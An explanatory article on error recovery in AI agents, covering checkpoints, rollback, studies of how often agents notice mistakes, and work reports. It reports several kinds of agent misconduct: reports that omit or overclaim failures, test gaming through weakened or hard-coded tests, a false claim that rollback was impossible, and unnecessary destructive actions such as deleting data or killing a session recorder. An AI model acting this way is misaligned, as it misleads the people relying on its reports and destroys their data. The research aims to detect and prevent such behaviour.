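# Backtracking and error admission in AI agents: how they undo mistakes and report them

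## What mistakes, recovery and error reports are in an agent system

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action and sees the result before choosing the next one. Agents edit files, run commands, change databases and send messages, often for dozens of steps without a person watching, and some of those steps are wrong. Error recovery covers whether the agent detects a wrong step, what it can undo, what it can only compensate for, and what it reports to the people who rely on its work.

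Most of the vocabulary comes from databases and fault-tolerant computing, where engineers have used checkpoints and rollbacks for decades. These methods do not carry over to agents unchanged. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent's model writes each request afresh, so a server may treat a retry as a new request. An entry in an agent's memory can also be false even when the stored data is intact.

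### The loop, the harness and the record

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes a short session in which a user asks for a fix to some failing tests. The model calls a tool to run the tests, and the software around it runs them and returns three failures. The model then calls tools to read two files, edit one of them and run the tests again, and all three pass. Its final response is "Fixed the auth bug, all three tests pass now." This response contains no tool call, which ends the loop.

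A work report is the agent's account to a person or another agent of what it did and found. The model's context is the text it can see at any moment, including the record of its earlier steps. The software around the model is the harness, which Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) defines as the scaffolding that supplies the loop, tools, context management and guardrails. The harness matters for recovery because it determines whether the agent has a saved state to return to and how many turns it gets before the run stops.

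A trajectory is the full sequence of thoughts, actions and observations in one run. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 trajectories in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*. The trajectories averaged around 30 steps on software and terminal tasks, and the longest had 200. Few people will read that much for every job, so they often have to rely on the work report instead.

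Some agents also hand parts of a job to subagents, separate agents with their own contexts. According to Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, only a subagent's final message returns to the main agent, which may summarise it for the user. The user therefore hears of a subagent's mistake only if the subagent reports it and the main agent passes it on.

### Three kinds of damage

In an invented example, a small shop asks an agent to move its customer database to a new layout and to send a marketing email about the new account page. At step 12, the agent drops the column `opt_out` because an old comment in the code describes it as a duplicate. At step 13, it emails all 1,200 customers, including 300 who had opted out of marketing, because the table no longer shows who they are. At step 14, it starts to build the new preferences table, and the script stops with an error because it needs the deleted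 `opt_out` values.

The mistake caused damage in three places. The agent's context still contains the claim that the column was a duplicate. (Saying that an agent "believes" something here means only that the claim is in its context and later steps build on it.) The environment state, meaning the files, databases and processes that the agent's actions change, is missing a column. In the outside world, 300 emails have been sent, and restoring the database won't recall them. An effect of this last kind is called an external effect.

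| Where the damage is | In the invented example | Remedy | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | The claim that `opt_out` is a duplicate | Correct the claim and recheck the steps that relied on it | The missing column and the emails |
| Environment state | The missing column | Restore the values from a saved copy | The false claim and the emails |
| Outside world | 300 unwanted emails | A new action that offsets the harm, such as an apology | The emails themselves |

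All three can occur in one run. Wang and colleagues describe a real run in a simulated software company, in which an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was located. The agent renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for an answer. It falsely believed it had asked Turner, it had changed a shared user directory, and its message was in the wrong person's inbox. Restoring the agent's own state would have removed only the false belief.

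A product can restore an agent's context and environment separately. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a user can go back to an earlier point in the conversation, in the files, or in both. If the user restores only the files, the false claim stays in the context and the agent may well repeat the step. Restoring only the conversation leaves the context describing files that have since changed.

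Wang and colleagues had a language model assess, from the written records of 95 failed runs, whether restoring the agent's own state would have been enough. The model judged that it would have been in 35 runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or a rule for stopping, so a restored agent would have met the same fault again. The split is rough because no human checked the model's consistency and the agents were not rerun. Almost none of the runs touched a shared or outside system, so the count is mostly evidence about damage to the context and does not show how often external effects would keep a restore from working.

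### Mistake, failure and recovery

Rahman and colleagues define a mistake as a step that meets three conditions: it commits the agent to something and does more than read, it is wrong on the evidence the agent had at that moment, and it leads away from any path that could still solve the task. They allow for a later step that offsets the mistake. The second condition excludes hindsight. Step 12 was therefore a mistake if the agent in the shop had already seen that the two columns held different values, but not if the misleading comment was all it had to go on. In both cases, the column is gone and someone has to repair the damage.

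Wang and colleagues use the older engineering distinction between a fault (the candidate cause), an error (a deviation in the state) and a failure (a breach of what the task required). Trusting the comment was the fault, the missing column was the error, and sending marketing to people who had refused it was the failure. If the agent had restored the column before step 13, the error would not have led to a failure.

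Recovery is harder to define, because researchers count it differently. Rahman and colleagues count a run as recovered if the agent makes a mistake but still solves the task, which happened in 30.5% of the runs with a mistake. This is easy to measure, but it can include runs in which the agent did serious damage. In one of their runs, the agent freed space on a full disk by deleting the largest directory it could find. The benchmark scored the run as solved, even though that directory held the only copy of a long-running experiment.

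Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *UndoBench*, set a stricter test. They ran each task twice from the same random seed, once undisturbed and once with a fault, and counted a recovery only if the agent reached the goal with no external effect missing and none duplicated. Their main measure is a conditional probability,

P(success | fault, competent),

where "competent" means that the agent solved the undisturbed version. Two small open models solved 83.5% of the undisturbed runs. When a server carried out the request but its confirmation got lost, they recovered in 46.7% of the runs they had shown they could do. The models are small by current standards, but tests with commercial models showed the same gap. Skill at a task is a poor guide to skill at recovering from trouble in it.

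Full recovery means bringing the context, the environment state and the outside world back to an acceptable condition. In the shop, this takes four jobs.

### Notice, restore, compensate, report

The agent first has to notice its mistake. At step 14 it gets an error about a missing column, which it has to trace to its own action at step 12. It might instead do something easier: treat the script as faulty and fill the new table with a default value, "accepts marketing", for everyone. The script would then run and the checks would pass, but every customer would be signed up for marketing.

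A checkpoint is a saved copy of the context, the environment state or both. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a pair, dₜ = (cₜ, sₜ), where cₜ is the context and sₜ is the environment state at step t. Rollback means restoring a checkpoint and continuing from there. Backtracking means returning to an earlier point, usually by rollback, and taking a different path. According to *AgentRewind*, an agent without checkpoints "can only append corrective actions". This is forward repair, which means fixing the mistake with further steps from the current state.

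What the agent in the shop can restore depends mostly on what somebody prepared before step 12. In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) used a script to apply a fixed set of mistakes to four common database systems. Once a destructive change was final, none could undo it without preparation. With the minimum backup that each system's documentation describes, every protected row came back. PostgreSQL and SQLite can also take back a dropped table before the change is final, while the transaction (a group of changes that the database applies together) is still open. MySQL and MariaDB make such a change final at once.

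The backup test was easy because nobody had written to the database between the backup and the mistake. In a working shop, a full rollback to last night's copy would lose the orders placed since then. It is better to load the backup alongside the live database and copy back only the `opt_out` values. This is forward repair, though it needs a saved copy. Claude Code's built-in checkpoints would not supply one, because they cover edits made with the agent's file-editing tools but not changes made by shell commands.

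Rolling back the context can also cause mistakes. If the harness restores it to just before step 12, the false claim may go, but so does the record of the email sent at step 13, and the agent may send the email again when it reaches that item on its list. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, warns of the same problem with payments and found that only 27 of the 435 works it covered expose any rollback mechanism. AgentRewind adds a summary of the abandoned attempt to the restored context, but this helps here only if the agent included the email in the summary.

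The third job is to compensate, which means taking a new action to offset one that the agent cannot undo. Sah and colleagues sort the effects of tools into reversible, compensatable and irreversible. A refund offsets a payment fairly well. An email is harder to offset because "a sent message stays sent", as Wang and colleagues put it, and they add that compensation can itself fail. In the shop's case, an apology would be one more email that the recipients hadn't asked for. It isn't obvious that the agent should send it, because the shop's owner might prefer to wait for complaints or take legal advice first.

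The owner can make that choice only after hearing about the emails, so the agent's fourth job is to report what happened. The agent could write "Migration complete, all checks pass," which may be true but omits the mistake and the emails. It could instead write: "I dropped `opt_out` by mistake and restored it from last night's backup. Before that, 300 customers who had refused marketing received the email. I have not contacted them."

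### Mistakes the agent misses and mistakes it leaves out

There are two possible explanations for the short report. The agent may have filled in the default values without connecting the error to its own action, so it knew of no mistake to report. Or it may have had the drop, the repair and the emails in its context and left them out of the report. An agent that misses its mistakes needs better checks and better feedback from its tools, but more checking will do little for an agent that has the facts and omits them. The shop's owner, who sees only the report, cannot tell which happened.

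*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) separates the cases by comparing the final response with the agent's own record, so nobody has to guess at motives. An overclaim is a statement that the record contradicts. An omission leaves out a known gap or failure without making an explicit false claim, and an admission discloses it. The short report is an omission if the drop and the emails are in the agent's record, and it would be an overclaim if it added "no data was lost at any point". In the paper's file-review tests, most reports on incomplete work were overclaims or omissions.

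It can be hard to tell whether an agent missed a mistake or left it out of its report, because evidence can be in an agent's context without influencing anything it does. Wang and colleagues therefore record separately whether an agent never saw the contrary evidence, had it but never mentioned it, or acknowledged it and carried on. In one of their runs, a checking agent noted that some gyms' distances were "simulated" and still reported those gyms as verified. Whether that agent "knew" depends partly on how the word is defined, but the evidence was in its record and a reader of the report needed it.

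An agent can admit to a mistake it did not make, so admissions need checking as well. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* describes agents that are falsely accused.

In one task from this 2026 paper, a compliance officer claims a security scan has flagged a public post, but the local record shows the security team had approved it. Two models took the post down. MiniMax-M2.7 reported the removal as routine procedure, while GPT-5.6-Sol partly accepted that there had been a leak. GPT-5.6-Sol's report sounds more candid but is less accurate about the original post.

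### Why undoing and reporting belong together

Once the agent in the shop has copied the column back, the database looks as if the mistake had never happened. The tests pass, and nothing in the final state points to step 12. A better repair leaves fewer traces for the person who relies on the work. That person can't explain the first complaint when it arrives, and has no reason to ask why an agent could drop columns in a live database.

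Rollback can also remove traces of a failed attempt from the agent's own context. If the harness restores an earlier context, the agent that writes the final report may have no record of the attempt to disclose. Someone has to keep that record outside the state that rolls back.

Recovery also depends on error reports, because people decide what to repair from what the agent tells them. Kaya and colleagues describe a July 2025 case in which a Replit agent deleted a production database and told its user that rollback was impossible, but the platform's rollback then restored the data. A user who believed the agent might not have tried it.

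An agent may also never send a report. Kaya and colleagues tested live agents, using small models and a limit of 15 turns, and found no usable account in at least 20% of the trials that caused damage, mostly because the agent ran out of turns before reporting. Repairs also use up turns, so an agent that waits to report until everything is fixed risks sending no report.

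## How agents notice or miss their own mistakes

The agent in the fictional shop can restore the lost data and report the mistake only if it traces the error at step 14 to its own action. Researchers first studied how models notice their own mistakes in a simpler setting, where a model had no tools and could only reread its own answer.

### Self-correction without outside feedback

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, review the answer and answer again, without telling them whether the first answer was right. On 200 school maths problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and 89.0% after two. Some earlier studies reported gains from such reviews, but they used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising, and a user who needs the model wouldn't have those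 answers.

*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) tested finding a mistake separately from fixing it. The researchers showed five models chains of reasoning and asked which step contained the first error. GPT-4 did best, answering correctly 52.9% of the time, although the tasks were simple, such as sorting words alphabetically, and human annotators without special training almost always agreed on them. When told where the error was, a model could correct many of the wrong answers.

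Earlier findings suggested that models mainly lacked the ability to find errors. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that detecting errors and correcting them are less closely linked. GPT-3.5 detected 81.5% of its errors and corrected 26.8%, while a Claude model detected 10.1% and corrected 29.1%. A model can correct an answer it never recognised as wrong by solving the problem again.

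Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, asked whether models miss their errors because they lack the knowledge to see them. Tsui planted the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own answer, and calculated a "blind spot":

1 − P(correct | error in the model's answer) / P(correct | error in the user's message).

A blind spot of 0 means that the model does equally well in both cases, and 1 means that it never recovers from an error in its own answer. Across 14 open models without built-in reasoning, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3%, so the models often had the knowledge but did not use it. Tsui attributes this to training data. Ordinary example conversations hardly ever contain a correction, whereas examples written by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, contain dozens. But planted errors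 may exaggerate the effect. When Tsui took errors that models had made and failed to catch on their own and presented them as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%.

The 2023 result holds less well for newer models. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) found that review without feedback improved the pooled results of five models on every benchmark tested. The largest gains came on a logic puzzle whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 75.6% to 93.6% on this puzzle and changed none of its correct answers to wrong ones. On a set of hard multiple-choice questions, the same model changed a right answer to a wrong one in 13.25% of cases and scored slightly lower after review. Review seems to help most when the model has some way to check its answer. Agents often do, because they can run the programs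 they have just written.

### The TRAVERSE study

In September 2026, Rahman and colleagues published the largest study of how agents handle their first mistake. They collected 1,851 runs on terminal tasks, 565 on software engineering and 102 on biological data analysis. They call the terminal tasks "computer use", but the agents typed commands rather than using a graphical desktop.

Two annotators independently marked the first mistake in each run. A third settled disagreements, and the team discarded the few runs that remained unclear. The two annotators' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.77 for whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 for which step it was. Those are good values for this kind of work, but careful readers still sometimes disagree about where a run went wrong.

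The annotators found a first mistake in roughly 1,125 of the 2,518 runs, and the study's headline percentages are shares of that group:

- In 30.5% (343 runs), the agent still solved the task.
- In 38.5%, nothing in the agent's later reasoning acknowledged the mistake.
- In 72.6%, the agent kept acting without correcting it.

Language models judged the second and third of these from the agents' written reasoning. Agents that noticed a mistake had usually just received an error message. When nothing was visibly broken, they noticed it in only about one run in seven. The percentages exclude another 588 failed runs in which no single step caused the failure.

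An agent's first mistake is often harder to see than later ones. Faulty actions, such as invalid commands, made up 45% of all mistakes but only 24% of first mistakes, while reasoning and planning errors made up 46% of first mistakes. A rejected command therefore often results from a false assumption several steps earlier, and an agent that fixes only the command leaves that assumption in place.

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,184 failed terminal runs. The error that decided the outcome came at a median of step 7, but the first visible sign of trouble came around step 16. By about step 12, half of the runs had passed the point after which the agent never got back on track. Many agents therefore got their first warning too late to recover, at least the way they were working. In 57.9% of the failed runs, the agent had the information it needed to avoid the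 error, or could have looked it up, but ignored it, misread it or never checked.

### How one mistake leads to others

If each step is correct with probability p, and the steps are independent, an agent completes t steps without a mistake with probability pᵗ. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this to calculate how long a task can be before the chance of a flawless run falls to s:

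H = ln(s) / ln(p).

If an agent gets each step right 97% of the time, its chance of making no mistakes falls below one half at step 23. Many agent tasks are longer than that, so even a good agent will often have mistakes to recover from.

Agents are more likely to get a step wrong when they got the previous one wrong. In the software runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, the error rate was 3.0% after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one, about 14 times as high. On terminal tasks, it was 5.3% after a correct step and 58.1% after a wrong one, about 11 times as high. This doesn't prove that the first error caused the second, since a hard task would also produce several errors in a row.

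Sinha and colleagues tested directly whether earlier errors cause later ones, though on a much simpler task. Models had to look up numbers and keep a running total, and the researchers rewrote the earlier turns to make a chosen share of the model's previous answers wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100, even though the researchers scored only whether it correctly updated the previous total, right or wrong. Larger models had the same weakness, but models that reason before answering, which most current agents use, did not. If these agents' errors still cluster, a more likely explanation is that later steps build on a false claim or a damaged file, as in the shop.

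Rahman and colleagues found that the final step looked correct on its own in about 84% of the failed software and terminal runs they studied.

### Noticing a mistake and recovering from it

Rahman and colleagues compared domains and found that agents that noticed their mistakes more often did not reliably recover more often. Software agents' reasoning missed the mistake in 76% of cases, yet they went on to solve the task in 72%. Agents on terminal tasks usually noticed the mistake but solved the task in only 19%. These percentages are shares of the runs with a first mistake. In the small science sample, agents mostly missed their mistakes and also failed to recover.

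Rahman and colleagues give feedback as the explanation. A software agent can run the project's tests, find which one fails and edit the code until it passes. It may do this without ever writing that its earlier step was wrong. An agent on a terminal task may detect that something is wrong but have no test to check whether a repair has worked.

Comparing agents within one domain supports this. Software agents recovered 76% of the time whether or not they had noticed the mistake, and agents on terminal tasks recovered 18% of the time if they had noticed it and 16% if they had not. (The two software figures do not average to 72%, presumably because the judge models did not score every run.) But the domains also differ in task difficulty, and nobody ran the same tasks with and without tests. The authors call the findings on recovery and noticing "directional" because the samples are smaller than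 for their other results.

Zhao and colleagues' findings seem to differ. Error signals appeared about equally often in successful and failed runs (74% and 72%), but agents responded to at least one of them in 92% of the successful runs and only 37% of the failed ones. Responding here means changing course, not just acknowledging an error. The method also explains part of the gap, because the count for failed runs stops at the point of no return, which often comes before the first visible error signal.

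Agents can also have evidence of a mistake and not act on it. Wang and colleagues had a language model annotate 95 failed runs. In 68 of them, evidence contradicting the error appeared before the run failed, and in 60 of those 68, no agent acted on it. Usually the evidence was in an agent's input and the agent never mentioned it, but in 19 runs an agent acknowledged the evidence and continued as before.

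*When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) measured recovery by whether agents fixed each individual error, not just by whether they completed the task. On graphical desktop tasks, agents fixed 54.8% of their errors, typically within two steps; on web tasks, they fixed 32.8%, typically within three. They completed 60.0% of the tasks in which they fixed every error, but only 18.0% of those in which they fixed some and 20.6% of those in which they fixed none, so an agent can fix most of its errors and still fail because of one it left unfixed.

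Newer models may also recover more often. On the same desktop tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 fixed 64.4% of its errors, while the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet fixed 43.8%. Rahman and colleagues studied software and terminal runs from 2025 agents, using Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and three open models. Their 30.5% figure is probably too low for the best current agents, although nobody has repeated the measurement.

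### Harmful steps in successful runs

An agent can also do harm without making a mistake in the sense used so far. Rahman and colleagues audited all their runs for unsafe actions, including those the benchmarks scored as solved. Their main judge model flagged 65. None was necessary for the task, 75% were irreversible, and in 97% the agent acknowledged no risk. The most common were overwriting files (19), deleting data (17) and destroying databases (13). In one run, the agent killed the process that was recording its own session, and the benchmark still scored the task as solved.

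Sixty-five unsafe actions in 2,518 runs is not many, and the count depends on the judge. Between 3 and 14 solved runs contained an irreversible, destructive action, depending on which of two models judged them. More important for detection, annotators had labelled 54% of the unsafe actions as correct steps. They asked whether a step led away from solving the task, and deleting somebody else's files may not. A monitor that looks only for task errors would miss these steps, and a simple search for dangerous commands would miss an estimated 77% of all the unsafe actions.

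### Other models as judges, and Scout

Another model might find the mistakes an agent misses. Rahman and colleagues turned 1,423 of the runs into a benchmark, TRAVERSE, and asked six models to name the step with the first mistake. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on software runs, naming the right step in 26.8% of them, and GPT-5.5 did best on terminal runs, with 32.3%. Claude Opus 4.6 got only 7.2% on software runs. The models' answers were often close, and GPT-5.5's was within three steps of the mistake in about half of the runs. On the much shorter science runs, GPT-5.5 named the exact step in 63.2%, although that sample contains only 38 failed runs.

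At deciding whether a run contains an error at all, the best judges did only slightly better than a judge that flagged every run would. The study scores this task with F1, which combines precision (how many of the flagged runs really had an error) and recall (how many of the runs with an error the judge flagged). The best scores were 69.9% on software and 88.2% on terminal tasks. Flagging every run would score about 68% on software and about 86% on terminal tasks, where three quarters of the runs contain an error. On software, GPT-5.5 caught 82.0% of the faulty runs, but about two in five of the runs it flagged had no error. Claude Opus 4.6 missed most of the faulty software runs, catching 31.7%.

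Rahman and colleagues then trained a small model, Scout, to do this one job. With 4 billion parameters, it is far smaller than the judges. It first learned from written analyses of 1,904 runs and then from rewards for its own analyses. The reward had to be designed with care, because most steps in any run are correct. Let R_c be the share of correct steps that the model leaves alone and R_i the share of wrong steps that it catches. If the reward were the average of the two, a model that called every step correct would get (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5 without finding a single mistake. Scout's reward for a failed run uses the product instead:

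r = 0.7 · R_c · R_i + 0.3 · v,

where v is 1 if the model's overall verdict on the run is right and 0 otherwise. Calling every step correct now earns nothing. On 258 runs that it had not seen in training, Scout located mistakes better than the large models.

The researchers tested whether this helps agents by letting Scout choose among several complete attempts at the same task. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, success rose from 81.8% for a single attempt by Claude Opus 4.6 to 90.2%, a gain of seven or eight tasks out of 89. On SWE-Bench Verified, it rose from 75.6% to 78.0%, only 1.2 points above the best single agent, Gemini 3.5 Flash, at 76.8%. On the science tasks, it rose from 50.1% to 53.2%.

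Choosing among finished attempts is useful when each attempt can run in its own copy of the environment. It would not have helped the shop, because three attempts could have meant three rounds of emails. The researchers suggest that a model like Scout could also stop an agent partway through a run, but they did not test this.

### Signals a harness can use

A harness can check for mistakes without relying on the agent's own judgment. It can detect failing tests, repeated actions and steps that have no effect, or have a second model review the work.

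A failing test is probably the most useful signal, because it comes from outside the model and usually points to a particular fault. But tests cover only what somebody thought to test. In the shop example, the script runs and the checks pass even when the new table is filled with "accepts marketing". Rahman and colleagues also found cases where agents wrote tests that were too weak or hard-coded the expected output to make a test pass.

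Repetition is easy to detect without a model. *DeLoop* (2026) records each tool call with its result, ignoring differences in the call's formatting, and treats the agent as looping if the same pair has occurred before. A repeated call with a new result doesn't count, so an agent can keep checking whether a long job has finished as long as the answer changes. The coding agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) uses a cruder rule that compares only the tool's name and arguments over the last 20 calls. This catches a loop within three repetitions, but it could also interrupt an agent that has good reason to repeat a call. Its developers added the rule after they saw agents repeatedly trying to read a file that did not exist, which a limit on the number of steps was too coarse to catch.

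*The cognitive companion* (2026) points out that rules of this kind miss an agent that keeps repeating itself but words each attempt differently. In the failed runs studied by Zhao and colleagues, after the point of no return, agents mainly repeated the same approach in 15% of runs and kept repairing the wrong problem in 24%. Agents in the second group also wasted more steps, and a loop detector may miss them because each repair can be new.

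When the harness in *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) detects a loop, it sends the model a message saying that the same attempt has produced the same failure and that it should try a different action. This can get an agent out of the loop, but it doesn't correct a false belief. In the runs that Wang and colleagues examined, some agents detected their loops and made a new plan. The plan typically changed the next action but kept the belief that had caused the loop, and the loop then returned in another form. Agents responded to trouble in 34 of the 95 runs, and no response completely removed the error.

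A step that has no effect can be the first sign of a mistake, but it is easy to overlook. In one run that Zhao and colleagues describe, an agent was meant to enter a code repository and build a website there. Its command at step 2 left it in the starting directory and printed nothing, just as a successful change of directory would. The agent built the whole site in the wrong place and got its first error at step 23, when it tried to save the work to the repository. A harness that compared the working directory before and after step 2 would have detected that it hadn't changed. But many good steps, such as reading a file, change nothing either, so the harness would also need information about what each step was supposed to do. Such a comparison also can't catch mistaken steps that work exactly as intended, such as dropping `opt_out`.

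A second model can in principle catch all of these, including the wrong repairs. Wang and colleagues had a model annotate their failed runs in hindsight, and it labeled 74% of them as having an error that an independent reviewer could have caught by reading the unused evidence. Zhao and colleagues found much lower rates in a live test, in which they showed Claude Sonnet 4.6 the beginning of a run and asked whether it had already passed the point of no return. The model caught 18.2% of such cases when given only the task's name and 28.8% when also given the main requirements. It rarely answered yes before a run had reached that point. The requirements helped most with errors that are invisible without them, such as ignored instructions, for which the detection rate rose from 3% to 22%.

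A reviewer can also interrupt an agent that was about to fix an error by itself, so the timing of reviews matters. Duan and colleagues built a predictor of which errors an agent would not go on to fix. Depending on the agent's model, it identified between 59% and 75% of these errors, and about 70% of its warnings were right. However, annotators had already located the errors for the predictor, while a harness in a live run would have to find them first.

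## Saving an agent's state and restoring it

An agent that notices its mistake in time still needs a state saved before the mistake, and that state must include everything the agent's next steps will rely on. Zhuang and colleagues published a recovery system called AgentRewind in August 2026, and they also measured what happens when a rollback restores only part of the state.

### What AgentRewind saves and restores

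AgentRewind sits between the agent and the folder it works in. Each time the model makes a decision, AgentRewind saves the context and the state of the folder together in one checkpoint, so both always come from the same moment.

The agent gets two extra tools for going back. One lists up to 80 earlier checkpoints, with a summary of what the agent did after each and which files changed. With the other, the agent picks a checkpoint dₖ and writes a note m about the failed attempt, covering for example which assumptions proved false and what to try instead. AgentRewind adds m to M, the set of notes from all rewinds so far, and restores both parts of the checkpoint:

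s′ₖ = sₖ

c′ₖ = Inject(cₖ, M).

The files and context are back as they were at step k, except that the context has one added message containing the notes. The agent continues from there and can rewind again as often as it chooses.

To rewind an agent, the software starts a fresh process and reads the earlier model answers and tool results from a log instead of rerunning the steps before the checkpoint. If the agent sent an email at step 3 and rewinds to step 8, it does not send the email again.

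AgentRewind restores only the working folder. It does not undo network requests or calls to outside services, or restore the state of running programs. Even inside the folder, it leaves files with secrets untouched, deletes caches, and does not save empty directories or most file permissions. If the folder is a Git repository (Git is the standard tool for recording versions of code), a rewind restores the files but leaves the agent's later commits in the history. The fictional shop's customer database probably runs on a server outside the folder, in which case AgentRewind would not have brought back the `opt_out` column.

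### The Astropy case

In one task that Zhuang and colleagues describe in detail, an agent running on GPT-5.4 mini had to repair Astropy, a Python library for astronomy, so that it handled FITS image files correctly. The agent also had to generate a catalogue of image files. Six of these files were deliberately malformed to test that the library rejects bad input, and the agent had to leave them unchanged.

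An agent that could only continue from its current state repaired the library, then ran the catalogue generator in the wrong mode. The generator could not read the six malformed files, so it overwrote them with valid images. The agent had no copy of the originals. It later created new malformed files, which the library correctly rejected, but their contents differed from the originals, and the run ended with 9 of 10 requirements met.

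Another agent restarted from the beginning after each failure, with a record of its earlier failures in its context. Each restart restored the six files but also undid the finished library repair. The agent restarted 26 times and kept failing in different ways, sometimes damaging the files again and sometimes leaving out a changelog entry. Its last attempt met 8 requirements.

The agent with AgentRewind made the same mistake with the mode setting. It rewound to the checkpoint just before it ran the generator. This restored the six files and kept the library repair. Its note recorded what the wrong setting had done. The agent then ran the generator with the right setting and met all 10 requirements.

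### How much rollback helped

The Astropy task comes from MettleBench, a benchmark that Zhuang and colleagues built to test AgentRewind. It has 82 tasks adapted from five existing engineering benchmarks. Each task has 5 to 12 requirements, which a program checks in a fixed order. The team also ran GPT-5.4 on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, which other researchers built. The table gives the share of tasks solved.

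| After a failed submission, the agent... | MettleBench, GPT-5.4 | MettleBench, GPT-5.4 mini | Terminal-Bench 2.0, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continues from the current state | 62.2% | 33.7% | 78.7% |
| Restarts from the beginning with a record of its failures | 78.0% | 43.1% | 70.8% |
| Can rewind with AgentRewind | 87.8% | 51.2% | 83.1% |

On MettleBench, GPT-5.4 gained 25.6 points from rollback and 15.8 from restarting alone, so rollback's advantage over restarting is about 10 points. For GPT-5.4 mini the advantage is 8 points, which could be due to chance after correcting for the number of comparisons. On Terminal-Bench, restarting did worse than continuing, and AgentRewind solved only four more tasks than continuing did. Rollback helped most on tasks where an agent that simply continued needed many steps. In two other harnesses, rollback raised GPT-5.4's success rate from 58.5% to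 81.7% and from 67.1% to 82.9%.

The researchers also tried to prevent mistakes instead of undoing them. A small guard model reviewed each action in advance and blocked those it judged unsafe. With this guard, GPT-5.4 solved 34.1% of the MettleBench tasks, far fewer than without it.

MettleBench probably favours rollback, because its tasks include many operations that the usual tools cannot undo, such as dropping a database column or overwriting a source file. These operations are common in real engineering work, but they are also where a saved copy helps most. However, every task has a solution that needs no rollback, and at least 70 of the 82 tasks could each be solved by at least one model that only continued.

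A bigger limitation is that whenever an agent submits incomplete work, the benchmark returns a plain-language message identifying the first requirement that fails. Agents under every strategy get this message, so it doesn't explain the differences between strategies. But it means agents don't have to notice for themselves that something is wrong, which they often fail to do. After each failure, the AgentRewind agents also get a prompt to decide whether to repair the work or go back. Few working agents have a checker like this, and without one an agent may see no reason to rewind.

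In a further experiment, Zhuang and colleagues collected 50 MettleBench runs that had ended because the agent failed on the same requirement five times in a row. They made two identical copies of each run's final context and files. One agent could only continue from there, while the other could also rewind. Both received a record of the failure and a request to try something different. The agents that could only continue solved 4 of the 50 tasks (8%), and those that could rewind solved 15 (30%). Because both started from the same position, earlier luck can't explain the difference. The 8% is low partly because the researchers chose runs in which continuing had already failed.

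### What happens when a rollback is incomplete

Zhuang and colleagues then removed one part of AgentRewind at a time and ran GPT-5.4 on all 82 tasks again.

| What a rewind does | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Restores files and context, adds the note | 87.8% |
| Restores files and adds the note, but keeps the current context | 65.9% |
| (No rewind: the agent continues) | 62.2% |
| Restores files and context, but adds no note | 51.2% |
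| Restores context and adds the note, but keeps the current files | 43.9% |

Two of the incomplete versions did worse than having no rollback. The worst restored the context but not the files. After a rewind, the agent's context describes the folder as it was at step k, but the folder still contains all the abandoned attempt's changes. In the Astropy task, the context would imply that the six malformed files were intact when the generator had already overwritten them. The agent's note could warn of this only if the agent knew about every change and listed it. An agent that continues without rewinding still has a record of its own actions.

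Leaving out the note also did harm. Without it, the restored context is the same text that led to the mistake. The researchers ran the model at temperature 0, where it always picks the most likely next word, so the same context tends to produce the same decision. They mention this risk but did not count how often agents repeated a decision. If repetition is the main cause of the harm, a higher temperature might reduce it.

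Restoring the files while keeping the current context led to only about three more completed tasks than continuing. This approach leaves the failed attempt's false conclusions in the context.

The researchers report no significance tests for this comparison, but success rates for GPT-5.4 agents that continued varied by only about 2 points between repeated runs, so the 11- and 18-point drops relative to continuing are unlikely to be noise.

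### Making snapshots cheap

Copying a whole project at every step would be slow, and most of the copy would be identical to the previous one. AgentRewind avoids this by keeping its own Git repository outside the working folder and recording the files there after each step. Git stores an unchanged file only once. To restore a checkpoint, AgentRewind compares the current files with the saved ones, deletes any that did not exist at the checkpoint, and puts back the rest.

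Restoring an agent's files doesn't restore its running programs. A coding agent may have a Python session open with data loaded in memory. If the harness restores only the files, the session still holds data that is no longer on disk. If it restores only the session, the files still include changes made after the session's state was saved. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats files and process memory as one state and restores them together.

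Older tools can save running programs, but slowly. CRIU (Checkpoint/Restore In Userspace) writes a Linux process's memory and open files to disk and can later rebuild the process from them. A virtual machine snapshot saves an entire simulated computer. Dong and colleagues measured E2B, a sandbox (an isolated environment in which an agent's commands run) that uses virtual machine snapshots. E2B took 1.07 seconds to save a checkpoint and 0.42 seconds to restore one. Another method, which copied the files back, restarted the agent's process and reran its earlier commands, took 14.2 seconds per restore. Copying the files accounted for only 4% of that time.

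DeltaBox is a sandbox that saves only the changes an agent makes to process memory and file data. In the coding runs from the DeltaBox study, an average step changed 12.2% of the process memory and about 0.005% of the file data.

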